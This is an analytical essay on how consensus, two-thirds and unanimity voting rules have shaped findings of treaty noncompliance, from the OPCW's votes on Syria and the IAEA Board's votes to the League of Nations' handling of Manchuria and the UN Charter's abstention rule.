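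Delegates are divided over how far consensus should govern any new bodies. *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that in February 2026 some argued that multilateral cooperation rests on consensus, while others feared that it would give each state a veto. At the next session, in August, the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, set the question aside so that other work could continue, and the session ended without settling it.

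By the end of August the working group had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This figure is a poor guide to the chance of success, because agreement on each paragraph is provisional until the group adopts the whole report. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and the United States held out on several points in August. The last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without an agreement the whole process risked "imploding".

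### The case for a single-state block, and the reply

Supporters of consensus argue that a weapons treaty achieves little if the states with the weapons stay out. Their best example is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which negotiators adopted in 2017 by 122 votes to one, with one abstention. No nuclear-armed state took part, and France said the treaty would not lead to the dismantling of any weapons. Consensus also makes it safer for a powerful state to stay in a negotiation, because the others cannot outvote it. States that doubt the need for new rules have stayed in the talks on autonomous weapons, which are held under a Geneva convention on conventional arms.

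Supporters also expect governments to carry out a text more faithfully if they have accepted it. Ebo and Prizeman report that many states consider consensus essential to credible and workable agreements, because disarmament directly affects national security. Consensus also protects minorities, because a small state with few allies can refuse a measure that it believes would leave it defenceless, however many others favour it.

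Strict consensus often leads to deadlock. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference failed in May 2026 because of a dispute over Iran, and Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that single regional issues also caused the 2015 and 2022 conferences to fail. The parties could vote, under rules like those of the biological weapons conferences, but they have never adopted a decision that way. Most believe that an outcome without consensus would carry little political weight. In the autonomous weapons talks, consensus has kept the sceptics involved but has also made substantive progress difficult, as Ebo and Prizeman acknowledge. Disarmament Insight (2012) accepts that the Conference on Disarmament has good reasons for its consensus rule, but argues that the states most eager to preserve the rule are also eroding it.

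The record is mixed on whether voting drives important states away for good. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to three, with 23 abstentions. UNIDIR counts the separate negotiations on landmines and cluster munitions as successes, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither resulting treaty.

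All these examples concern making new rules, where a state's consent matters because the state will have to carry them out. A finding of noncompliance applies a rule that the accused state has already accepted. A guilty state has good reason to object, and strict consensus lets it block a finding as easily as an innocent state could. Only states willing to accept a finding would receive one, as Romania and Libya did in Vienna.

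Ebo and Prizeman suggest that states could keep consensus for decisions that require action at home and use a lower threshold for political declarations. They do not apply this idea to findings, but the lower threshold would suit a finding that only states what happened and leaves any penalty to a later decision.

The United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, although its Executive Council can decide by a two-thirds majority and inspectors visit their declared sites. This is strong evidence against one argument for consensus, that powerful states would refuse to join a treaty under which others could vote to condemn them. All three gave up the power to block a finding alone, though they may have expected always to find the 14 states needed to block one.

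## Two-thirds voting at the chemical weapons body, and how abstentions count

OPCW members have tested their voting rules mainly on Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and promised to give up its chemical weapons. According to *Sanctioning Syria*, an analysis on the disarmament blog The Trench, Syria then carried out more than 300 chemical attacks between 2014 and 2018. Russia and China opposed every major decision against Syria, so a strict consensus rule would have produced no finding. Other members outvoted them four times between 2016 and 2021. Two of those decisions would have failed if abstentions had counted as votes cast.

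### One treaty, two ways of counting

Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets one voting rule for the conference of all member states and another for the 41-member Executive Council. Under paragraph 18, the conference can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, but only after trying for 24 hours to reach consensus and failing. The chair leads that effort and reports back before the 24 hours end.

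A motion passes in the conference if it gets at least twice as many yes votes as no votes and a quorum, which is a majority of all members, is present. Abstaining and absent states do not count toward the two-thirds, so the number of yes votes needed is not fixed.

The Executive Council, by contrast, needs a fixed 28 votes, two thirds of all its members, to decide a matter of substance. Paragraph 29 does not require it to seek consensus first or to wait 24 hours. Questions of procedure need a majority of all members, which is 21 votes. If members disagree about whether a question is procedural, the Council treats it as one of substance unless two thirds of all members decide otherwise, so sponsors who are short of 28 votes cannot easily present a finding as a procedural matter.

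### The votes on Syria

The first of the four votes followed a joint OPCW-UN investigation, which the UN Security Council had set up in 2015 to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The investigators concluded that government forces had dropped chlorine barrel bombs and that the militant group Islamic State had used sulfur mustard.

In October 2016 the United States proposed a decision on these results to the Executive Council, and Russia submitted a rival text. The United States then asked the Council to suspend its session. The OPCW's *Report of the Eighty-Third Session of the Executive Council* (2016) records 23 votes for the suspension, three against and 13 abstentions. That was enough for a procedural motion, but a decision on a matter of substance would have needed five more votes.

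Talks continued for four weeks. A source at the session told the news agency AFP that agreement had proved impossible, mainly because of Russian objections. Spain submitted a new draft on 3 November and revised it a week later, and the United States withdrew its own draft. On 11 November the Council adopted the Spanish text by 28 votes to four, with nine abstentions. All 41 members took part. If one supporter had abstained, the text would have failed despite a vote of 27 to four.

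Russia ended the joint investigation in November 2017 by vetoing its renewal in the Security Council. OPCW inspectors could still establish that an attack had happened, but they had no mandate to say who was responsible. Several governments responded by calling a special session of the conference, which any member can do with the support of a third of the membership. When the session opened on 26 June 2018, the OPCW had no power of its own to attribute attacks, and the United Kingdom and 30 other states proposed giving it one. The conference defeated five amendments and then adopted the British draft by 82 votes to 24. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counts 26 abstentions, while The Trench counts 27.

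The resulting Investigation and Identification Team issued its first report in April 2020. The team held the Syrian air force responsible for two sarin attacks and one chlorine attack on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The sarin had the same chemical signature as samples the OPCW had kept from Syria's declared stockpile.

On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council responded to the report by giving Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and related facilities and to resolve the open questions about its original declaration. It also ordered inspections of two airbases twice a year. *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons* (Masterson, 2020) calls the decision the organisation's most formal finding of a violation since the treaty took effect in 1997. Only Russia, China and Iran voted against it, according to AFP's *Syria condemned at chemical warfare watchdog over sarin attacks* (2020).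 The decision needed 28 yes votes, so at most ten of the 41 members can have abstained or stayed away.

Syria missed the deadline. The Council had recommended that the conference respond under Article XII, which allows it to suspend a member's rights. France led the proposal to suspend Syria's rights, with the support of 46 member states. After consensus talks failed, the conference adopted it on 21 April 2021 by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Quinn and Masterson (2021) note in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* that the organisation had never suspended a member's rights before.

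The penalty was modest. Syria could no longer vote in either body, stand for election to the Council or hold office. It could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it still had to accept inspections. The Convention does not allow the conference to expel a member.

The voting rules did not cause most of the delay between the first reports of attacks in 2014 and the finding in 2020. Until 2018 the OPCW lacked the authority to name a culprit, and the Russian veto had shut down the body that could. Once the new team had reported, the Council took three months to make its finding and the conference took another nine to impose a penalty. Those nine months included the 90-day deadline and a meeting that the pandemic had split in two.

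### Restoring Syria's rights by consensus

The 2021 decision suspended Syria's rights until the Director-General could report that Syria had done everything the Council demanded in July 2020. President Bashar al-Assad's government never met all of those demands. Rebels overthrew it in December 2024, and the new authorities opened sites and records to the inspectors.

The members then relaxed the condition. In October 2025 the Council encouraged the conference to reconsider the suspension if progress continued. The following month 44 states, including Syria, sponsored a decision to let the Council restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made". Armenia and Pakistan, which had voted against the suspension in 2021, were among the sponsors. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) states that the decision responds to Syria's specific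 circumstances and sets no precedent.

The conference adopted that decision by consensus, but Brazil, which had proposed and then withdrawn amendments, "dissociated itself from the consensus" (OPCW, *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, 2025). A state that dissociates itself records its disagreement without blocking the text or forcing a vote.

On 9 July 2026, six years after its finding, the Executive Council restored Syria's rights. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that this decision too passed by consensus. Qatar drafted it and 66 other states co-sponsored it. The conference did not have to approve the decision, because it had already handed the matter to the Council. At the conference's next meeting, in November 2026, Director-General Sabrina Dallafior spoke of "important progress" in Syria, according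 to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

Syria had not met the original condition. Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, writes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition* that 19 of the 26 issues the secretariat had raised were still open at the end of June 2026. Without consensus, the sponsors would have needed 28 votes, so 14 members could have kept the penalty in place by not voting in favour. A high threshold protects a state before a finding, but it can make a penalty hard to lift once the state has begun to cooperate.

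Syria's later disclosures support the contested 2020 finding. In June 2026 the new government amended the 2013 declaration to add facilities, munitions and storage sites that Assad's government had left out. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs. The new authorities have reasons to blame their predecessors, but the bombs are physical evidence that the earlier declaration was incomplete. They do not show who attacked Ltamenah, and the finding on that rests on the investigators' report. On undeclared weapons, at least, the two-thirds rule let the Council reach a correct finding that three members would have blocked under consensus.

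### How often the OPCW votes

Before the dispute over Syria, votes were rare. When the Council voted in 2016, Reuters reported that it "seldom votes on such matters". Within two years, votes had become common. *OPCW Member States Must Counter Russian Obstruction* (2021), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, counts 29 recorded votes between October 2018 and March 2021, or about one a month. Fifteen were in the conference and 14 in the Council.

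The count is only a partial record of the change. FDD starts it in October 2018 and says the two bodies began to publish voting results then, but the Council's report on its 2016 session had already listed how each member voted. The count also leaves out the special session of June 2018 and the suspension of April 2021.

Many of the votes concerned routine business. In November 2018 the conference adopted the next year's budget by 99 votes to 27, according to a British ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 13th December 2018* (2018). The budget included a 2.4 per cent increase, partly to pay for attributing attacks in Syria. A year later, after the 24-hour delay, it passed the next budget by 106 votes to 19. CBW Events records that most delegations that explained their votes had voted no or abstained, and that the main themes were a call for consensus and doubts about the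 legitimacy of the 2018 decision. Voting on one contested case probably made agreement harder on other matters, though some states opposed the budgets for unrelated reasons, such as how little money went to technical cooperation.

By 2025 the conference had largely gone back to consensus, with opponents dissociating themselves from decisions. Russia dissociated itself from the budget in November, and Russia, China and Iran dissociated themselves from the organisation's annual report. The United States dissociated itself from Iran's election to the Council. The conference still held a secret ballot for three Council seats reserved for Eastern Europe, and Russia failed to win one. The return to consensus does not mean that states now agree, because those that expect to lose a vote may see little point in forcing one.

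The members have been much more cautious about Russia than about Syria. In March 2018 a Novichok nerve agent harmed several people in Salisbury, England, including Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and Britain blamed Russia. FDD notes that neither Britain nor any other member proposed a decision condemning Russia over the attack. The only text that came to a vote was Russia's proposal for a joint British-Russian investigation, which the Council rejected in April 2018 with six votes for, 15 against and 17 abstentions.

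Those 15 votes may explain why Britain did not propose a finding. If the same states had supported a finding and the same six had opposed it, it would have passed under the IAEA's rule but fallen 13 votes short of the 28 the Council requires. The number had hardly changed three years later. In March 2021, after the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, 16 Council members signed a statement that called on Russia to explain what had happened.

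A finding against Russia would have had a better chance at the conference. In April 2021, 58 states there condemned the attack on Navalny in a joint statement. If all 58 had voted for a finding, Russia would have needed at least 30 no votes to block it, and only 15 states voted to protect Syria that week. But signing a statement is easier than voting to condemn a nuclear power, and Russia would have lobbied harder for itself than it did for Syria.

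### What an abstention is worth

The table compares the four Syria votes with the number of yes votes each one needed. The conference had 193 members at the time.

| Decision | Yes–no–abstain | Yes votes needed | Yes votes as a share of yes and no votes | Yes votes as a share of all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council, November 2016: condemnation | 28–4–9 | 28 | 88% | 68% |
| Conference, June 2018: attribution team | 82–24–26 | 71 | 77% | 42% |
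| Council, July 2020: finding and deadline | At least 28, 3 against, at most 10 abstaining or absent | 28 | At least 90% | At least 68% |
| Conference, April 2021: suspension | 87–15–34 | 68 | 85% | 45% |

Neither conference decision had the support of half the membership. Under the Council's rule, each would have needed 129 yes votes, close to the total number of states that took part. In April 2021, 57 members neither voted nor formally abstained. Most had not registered for the meeting, and others were out of the room or had lost their vote because they owed money. A rule that counts all members is harder to satisfy in a large conference, where many small states send nobody, than in a council whose members have permanent representatives in The Hague.

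Both decisions would have failed even under a milder rule requiring two thirds of all the states that answered the roll call, including those that abstained. The attribution team received 82 votes and would have needed 88, while the suspension received 87 and would have needed 91.

Under the conference's rule, sponsors also benefit from persuading opponents to abstain. Eight states that had voted no in 2018 abstained in 2021. If the eight had voted no again, the suspension would still have passed, but the yes share would have been 79 per cent instead of 85. In the Council, switching from no to abstention makes no difference, because a motion there needs 28 yes votes however the other members vote.

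The conference's rule has a weakness because it sets no minimum number of yes votes. With 15 states opposed in April 2021, 30 yes votes would have been enough to suspend Syria, as long as the others had stayed in the room and abstained. A finding that 30 of 193 states supported would carry little weight with the rest. The Council's rule prevents this, but it lets states block a finding without defending the accused state in public.

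### Recounting the IAEA's votes

The IAEA Board decides by a simple majority of those present and voting, so its past votes show how much a different rule could matter. The Board has 35 members, so a majority of all members is 18 yes votes and two thirds is 24. The table applies both thresholds, along with two thirds of those present and voting, to the Board's contested findings and its two later decisions to report Iran to the Security Council.

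| Vote | Yes–no–abstain | Majority of all members (18) | Two thirds of those present and voting | Two thirds of all members (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, July 1991 | 31–1–3 | Passes | Passes (22 needed) | Passes |
| North Korea, April 1993 | 28–2–4 | Passes | Passes (20 needed) | Passes |
| Iran, September 2005 | 22–1–12 | Passes | Passes (16 needed) | Fails by 2 |
| Iran, February 2006 | 27–3–5 | Passes | Passes (20 needed) | Passes |
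| Syria, June 2011 | 17–6–11 | Fails by 1 | Passes (16 needed) | Fails by 7 |
| Iran, June 2025 | 19–3–11 | Passes | Passes (15 needed) | Fails by 5 |
| Iran, September 2026 | 23–3–8 | Passes | Passes (18 needed) | Fails by 1 |

Raising the threshold from a simple majority to two thirds would not have changed any of the seven results, provided that abstentions stayed out of the count. Counting all members would have changed four. The treatment of abstentions therefore mattered more in these votes than the choice between a half and two thirds, because few governments on the Board vote against a finding, while many abstain.

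Under the OPCW Council's rule, the Board would have made no finding against Iran in 2005 or 2025, but it would have had enough votes to report Iran to the Security Council five months after the 2005 vote. The 2011 finding against Syria is the only one that would have failed even if the rule had required just a majority of all members. It was also the closest vote under the two rules that don't count abstentions. If three of the 11 abstaining states had voted no, the finding would have fallen short of two thirds of those present and voting. Under the Board's actual rule, all 11 would have had to vote no to block the finding, which would have produced a 17–17 tie.

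The result of September 2026 depended on whether one missing state counted toward the total. Only 34 of the Board's 35 members voted or abstained. The 23 yes votes were the minimum needed for two thirds of 34, but one short of two thirds of 35. A two-thirds rule therefore has to specify whether members that are absent, or that have lost their vote, still count.

This recount assumes every government would have voted the same way under a different rule, which is unlikely. An IAEA member that abstains today can expect a finding to pass without its help. If a finding needed 24 yes votes, the same abstention would help block it, and both sides would lobby that government much harder. Some abstaining states would probably vote yes if they thought the finding would otherwise fail. Others abstain because they do not want to condemn anyone, and they would find it easier to stop a finding by abstaining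 than by voting no.

Sponsors would also behave differently, perhaps softening a text to win the last few votes or never proposing it. FDD observes that OPCW members do not usually call a vote unless they know they have the majority. The OPCW Council's vote of November 2016 suggests that sponsors can reach a fixed target by bargaining. They negotiated for four weeks, replaced the American draft with a Spanish one and won exactly the 28 votes they needed. That was 68 per cent of the Council, hardly more than the 66 per cent of the IAEA Board that voted to report Iran in September 2026. The Board's sponsors did not need a 24th vote, but they might have found one with a little more bargaining. Sponsors would have had much more trouble finding seven more votes against Syria in 2011, when the evidence was weaker and 11 governments abstained.

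## The League of Nations, unanimity and the Lytton Report on Manchuria

In the early 1930s the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, applied two voting rules to the dispute over Japan's occupation of Manchuria, a region of north-eastern China. One rule let Japan defeat a demand that it withdraw its troops, though no other state voted against the demand. The League found against Japan under the other rule, which did not count Japan's vote. Japan was a great power with a permanent seat on the League's executive body, and neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has found a state of comparable standing in noncompliance.

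### Two rules in one Covenant

The League had an Assembly of all its members and a smaller Council, on which five great powers (Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) held permanent seats in 1933 (League of Nations, 1938). Article 5 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, required "the agreement of all the Members of the League represented at the meeting" for decisions in either body, so one vote against could block a decision. Absent states could not block one, and neither could abstaining states, at least in the Assembly. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that the Assembly counted abstention as absence (Hansard, 1932).

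Under Article 5, a simple majority could settle questions of procedure, including the appointment of committees of investigation. The US State Department's annotated edition, *The Covenant of the League of Nations*, also shows that an accused state without a Council seat could claim one temporarily, because Article 4 let any member sit on the Council while it discussed matters that specially affected that member. Unless another article made an exception, the Council therefore needed the accused state's agreement.

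Article 11 let any member bring a war or threat of war before the League, which could then take "any action that may be deemed wise and effectual". The article made no exception to the unanimity rule for the parties to a dispute, so both the accuser and the accused had to agree to the action.

Article 15 dealt with disputes "likely to lead to a rupture". The Council first had to attempt a settlement. If it failed, it had to publish a report on the facts with its recommendations. A majority could adopt the report, but it had legal force only if every Council member other than the parties agreed to it. All League members then promised not to go to war with a party that followed the recommendations. Without that agreement, each member kept the right to act as it thought necessary. Later "consensus minus one" rules also override the accused state's objection, but Article 15 set aside the accuser's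 vote too.

Either party could move the dispute to the Assembly by asking within 14 days. Under Article 15(10), an Assembly report had the same force as a unanimous Council report if all the Council members and a majority of the other League members supported it, not counting the parties to the dispute. The Assembly could therefore outvote states that had no Council seat, but every Council member except the parties kept a veto.

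### Japan's veto in October 1931

On the night of 18 September 1931, Japanese troops stationed along a Japanese-run railway began fighting at Mukden, now Shenyang, and started to occupy Manchuria. China appealed to the Council under Article 11. *The League of Nations Starts Its Conciliation Machinery* points out that this article did not automatically commit the League to act.

The Council did pass one resolution unanimously. On 30 September, with Japan's consent, it noted Japan's promise to withdraw its troops into the railway zone as soon as the safety of Japanese nationals allowed. Japan gave no date for the withdrawal, and on 8 October its army bombed the town of Chinchow.

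The Council next wanted to invite the United States, which had never joined the League, to sit in on its meetings. Japan objected, but the other members treated the invitation as a matter of procedure, which needed only a majority. Time's *International World Waltz* reported that Aristide Briand, the French statesman in the chair, replied to Japan, "Decided unanimously, excepting for one vote". Japan later protested that it had ratified the Covenant under a misapprehension if a majority could decide such an important matter. The OPCW Council's rule that doubtful questions count as matters of substance guards against this kind of dispute.

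The next draft was plainly a matter of substance. It called on Japan to start withdrawing at once and finish before the Council met again on 16 November, according to the text reprinted from the official journal of the League of Nations (1931). The American consul in Geneva described the debate in a telegram, *The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State*. China accepted the draft as a "bare minimum". Japan refused to set a date and wanted China to agree first on the "fundamental principles" of relations between the two countries. When other members asked what these were, the Japanese delegate said only that they would assure the safety of Japanese lives and property.

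When the Council voted on 24 October, Japan's counterproposal received only Japan's vote. Thirteen states then voted for the Council's draft, and Japan voted against it. *No Agreement*, a wire report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, names the 13, including China, and adds that the resolution had no legal value. In *Letter from Seán Lester to Joseph P. Walshe* (1931), the Irish delegate told Dublin that he could find no earlier roll-call vote at a public Council meeting. He also explained that the resolution did not bind the parties because Japan's vote had prevented the unanimity that Article 11 required.

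Briand again announced that the Council had adopted the text "unanimously except for one vote". A legal commentary, *The Report of the Assembly of the League of Nations* (1933), notes that this left some doubt at the time, but that the Assembly later made clear that the Council had not adopted the resolution. With 13 of 14 votes, the resolution would have passed easily under either of the OPCW's two-thirds rules. The Council did not disregard Japan's vote, although it could have done so on the principle that nobody should judge their own case, which the League's court had applied in its 1925 opinion on Mosul.

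### From Article 11 to Article 15

The Council was able to open an inquiry despite the unanimity rule because Japan proposed one in November. On 10 December it set up a Commission of Enquiry, chaired by the Earl of Lytton, to study the dispute on the spot. Article 5 would apparently have let a majority appoint the commission over Japan's objection, but its members could hardly have worked in Manchuria without Japanese cooperation. They saw their task more as finding a way to prevent further conflict than as assigning responsibility for past actions.

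Meanwhile, Japanese troops took Chinchow in early January 1932 and Harbin a month later, and heavy fighting broke out in Shanghai. On 29 January China invoked Article 15, under which Japan could no longer block a finding by itself. On 12 February, the last day the 14-day limit allowed, China asked for the dispute to be transferred to the Assembly.

The Assembly met in March and resolved that League members should not recognise any situation brought about by means contrary to the Covenant. The vote was 44 to none, with China and Japan abstaining. The Assembly also created a Committee of Nineteen, made up of its president, the 12 Council members that were not parties to the dispute and six elected states. The committee was to attempt conciliation and, if that failed, draft a report.

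Lytton's commission finished its report in September 1932, after a five-month tour of Japan, China and Manchuria. *After the Enquiry* summarises the findings. The commission did not accept that Japan's operations on the night of 18 September 1931 were legitimate self-defence. It also concluded that "Manchukuo", the new state Japan was sponsoring in Manchuria, did not come from a genuine local independence movement and depended on Japanese troops and officials.

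The commission also gave Japan's case a good deal of weight. It acknowledged Japan's large investments in the region and found that both countries had had legitimate grievances before the attack. It proposed a self-governing Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty, with foreign advisers and no armies, rather than simply a return to the earlier situation. Japan recognised Manchukuo on 15 September, before the League published the report.

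The League spent the winter on conciliation. Several small states wanted a quick decision against Japan, while Britain, France and other major powers hoped to persuade it to compromise. Japan disliked a plan to invite the United States and the Soviet Union to the talks, and the Committee of Nineteen agreed to drop it. But the committee would not delete a statement that keeping the existing regime in Manchuria was no solution. On 9 February 1933 it asked Japan whether it would accept a self-governing Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty. Japan answered five days later that recognising Manchukuo was the only guarantee of peace, and the committee completed its report.

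### The vote of 24 February 1933

In the report, the Assembly adopted Lytton's historical chapters. It recommended that Japan withdraw its troops into the railway zone and committed League members not to recognise Manchukuo. Time magazine recorded 42 votes in favour, with Japan against, Siam abstaining and 13 states absent or not voting. One press report in Papers Past's *League Condemns Japan* gave the vote as 49 to one, but Time's figures add up to 57, the number of states then in the League.

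The 42 votes included China's, which did not count. The table applies the test in Article 15(10) to the other 41.

| Group, leaving out China and Japan | Members | Yes votes needed | Yes votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| States on the Council | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Other League members | 43 | 22 | 29 |

Paul Hymans of Belgium, the Assembly's president, declared that the Assembly had adopted the report unanimously. The report received seven more votes than it needed from the ordinary members, but it also needed the support of all twelve Council members whose votes counted. A no from any one of them, including Britain, France, Germany and Italy, would have deprived it of legal force.

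This may help explain why the text was mild. According to Time's *The League World v Japan*, the report condemned Japan by implication but never explicitly called it an aggressor. The Assembly also did not declare that Japan had gone to war in breach of the Covenant, which would have obliged members to cut off trade under Article 16. A harsher text might have lost Britain's vote. Britain voted for this one, but within days Simon told the House of Commons that Japan's action did "not in the least resemble" one country's invasion of another.

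After the vote, the Japanese delegate, Yosuke Matsuoka, led his delegation out of the hall. Japan's army was already attacking Jehol, the next province, and occupied it in little more than a week. The Assembly took only one further step that day, appointing an advisory committee "to follow the situation" (League of Nations, 1933). When a British delegate asked the committee's members whether it was time to consider arms exports, France, Italy and Czechoslovakia called the question premature. Britain stopped issuing new arms export licences for both China and Japan, but let its manufacturers complete existing contracts.

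Japan gave notice of withdrawal from the League on 27 March 1933, complaining of "gross errors" in the Assembly's findings. The withdrawal took effect two years later, and Japan kept Manchuria until its defeat in 1945.

### Did unanimity ruin the League?

Critics often blame the League's failure on its unanimity rule, and in Manchuria the rule did delay a finding. The Assembly reached its finding 17 months after the attack. By then, Japan had conquered the region and recognised a new state there.

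But Japan's veto accounts for only about four of those months, from September 1931 until China invoked Article 15 in January. China could have invoked it sooner. In October, Lester still hoped that this would be unnecessary, because the League would gain more prestige if Japan withdrew its troops without it. The inquiry, the attempt at conciliation and the major powers' efforts to win Japan over took up the other 13 months.

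An earlier decision might not have achieved much either. The October resolution asked Japan to complete, by a fixed date, a withdrawal it had already promised in September. The Japanese army had kept advancing after that promise, and another resolution without penalties would probably not have stopped it. Such a resolution might have helped any officials in Tokyo who wanted to restrain the army. By February 1933, when the Assembly made its finding with almost no dissent, Japan had committed itself to Manchukuo, and it ignored the Assembly's recommendations.

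The League acted much faster in two later cases. Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935, and four days later the Council found that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant. Every member except Italy agreed, and Italy's vote did not count (Papers Past's *Breach of Covenant*). The Assembly then endorsed the finding without a vote, although TWL Ethiopia's *League of Nations Sanctions* gives the result as 50 votes to one with three abstentions. The Assembly's president took silence as agreement, and only Italy, Austria, Hungary and Albania disagreed. On 14 December 1939, two weeks after the Soviet attack on Finland, the Assembly found that the Soviet Union had broken the Covenant. The Council expelled it the same day under Article 16(4), which required the agreement of all the other Council members represented at the meeting. The State Department describes the decision as unanimous,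 although China, Greece and Yugoslavia abstained and Iran and Peru were absent.

Both decisions, like the finding against Japan, were made under rules that did not count the accused state's vote, so the voting rule cannot explain why the finding against Japan took so much longer. Italy's case was easier in some ways. The Council had been dealing with the quarrel since January 1935, and a committee was already drafting a report when the invasion began. Italy also invaded openly, whereas Japan claimed to be protecting its nationals and worked through a nominally independent state.

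The finding against Italy led to sanctions, but they were not enough to save Ethiopia. *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (1936), from Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs, shows that League members banned arms sales to Italy, restricted lending and stopped importing Italian goods. In January 1936 they were still asking experts whether an oil embargo would work. Italy conquered Ethiopia, and the League lifted its sanctions in July. After the League expelled it, the Soviet Union kept fighting Finland until Finland gave up territory in March 1940.

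Excluding the accused state's vote worked in these cases partly because no other Council member voted to protect that state. Austria, Hungary and Albania sympathised with Italy or depended on it, but none of them sat on the Council. If one had, it could have voted against the Council's report on the dispute and deprived it of legal force under Article 15, because the rule did not exclude the votes of the accused state's allies.

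With each finding, the League also risked losing a powerful member. All three accused states held permanent Council seats, and by the end of 1939 none was still a member. Japan left because of the finding against it. Italy gave notice more than two years after the finding against it, and the League expelled the Soviet Union. But Germany, the other great power to leave, gave notice in October 1933 over a disarmament dispute, without any finding against it.

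## Whether the accused state may vote

The League found against Japan, Italy and the Soviet Union under rules that did not count the accused state's vote. Later treaties have not all followed this rule. An accused state with a seat on the IAEA Board or the OPCW Executive Council may vote on a finding against itself, while the treaty on civil aviation bars the parties to a dispute from voting on it. Whether the accused state may vote makes little difference when a majority decides, but it matters a great deal when one objection can block a finding.

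### The Mosul opinion

Under an old legal principle, nobody should judge their own case, so a judge with a stake in a lawsuit steps aside. In 1925 the League of Nations had to settle whether the principle also applied to governments sitting on an international council.

The question arose from a dispute over the border between Turkey and Iraq. The Treaty of Lausanne of 1923 gave Turkey and Britain, which then controlled Iraq, nine months to agree on a frontier, after which the matter would go to the League Council. They failed to agree, mainly because both wanted the province of Mosul. Britain argued that the Council could impose a frontier, while Turkey argued that it could only help the two sides find one they both accepted. In September 1925 the Council asked the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League-era court in The Hague, whether its decision had to be unanimous and whether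 the parties could vote.

In November the Court held that the Council's decision had to bind both countries, because the treaty was meant to produce a definite frontier. The decision also had to be unanimous, because the Covenant required unanimity unless a clause provided otherwise, and none did here. But counting the parties' votes would have given each of them a veto and defeated the purpose of sending the dispute to the Council. The Court noted that several clauses of the Covenant already excluded such votes from the count. It concluded that the parties could take part in the debate and vote, but that their votes could not break unanimity.

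Turkey replied that the Council could adopt this opinion only by a unanimous vote that included Turkey's. The Council overruled the objection and applied the disputed rule to its own vote on the opinion, adopting it without counting the parties' votes. According to The Spectator (1925), the British delegate did not vote, while the Turkish delegate, Munir Bey, made a show of voting. The Council then fixed the frontier, and Turkey accepted it with a slight change in June 1926.

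In *Judicial imperialism and the PCIJ’s interpretation of the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2019), the legal scholar Valentin Jeutner calls the Court's appeal to the principle absurd. He argues that the principle protects the impartiality of judges, whereas the Council's members were political representatives dealing with a political dispute. If the principle applied to politics, no government could vote on a measure that affected it. Munir Bey made a similar point in 1925, when he told the Council that its members were politicians who ought to represent their own countries' interests.

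Jeutner's objection holds against a broad version of the principle. A narrower version would let governments vote on policies that affect them but not on whether they have broken a promise. A finding of noncompliance is more like a court judgment than drawing a border is. Even so, the objection reveals a weakness, because removing the accused state's vote does not make the other governments impartial.

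### The great powers and their own punishment

The founders of the United Nations applied the principle only in part. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter provides that in certain Security Council decisions "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting". The Soviet Union had wanted the permanent members to vote in every case, including their own. At Yalta in February 1945, it agreed with the United States and Britain that a party would abstain when the Council was trying to settle a dispute peacefully, but could vote on sanctions or force. The duty to abstain therefore applies to decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter and one clause on regional organisations, but not to decisions under Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and force.

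The rule is weak even within Chapter VI. It covers a "dispute" but not a "situation", the Charter's broader term, and the Council has no settled procedure for deciding which of the two it faces or who the parties are. Members have seldom abstained on this ground since 1960, when Argentina did not vote on its own complaint that Israeli agents had abducted Adolf Eichmann from its territory. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine, although the sponsors had removed a reference to Chapter VII. Later that year Russia proposed an investigation of American biological research in Ukraine and voted for it, while the United States voted against. Investigating a dispute falls under Chapter VI, so there is a reasonable argument that both states should have abstained from that vote.

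In 1946 the United States tried to go further than the Charter. Its delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. Punishment for breaking the rules would be certain, and Baruch insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The proposal would have removed the protection that the permanent members had kept for themselves at Yalta.

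Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a different plan. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones, each state would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay as it was. The Soviet Union regarded agreement among the permanent members as the basis of the United Nations. It also had practical reasons to object. Most members of the Security Council usually sided with the United States, and the United States, the only country with nuclear weapons, would have kept them until the new system was working.

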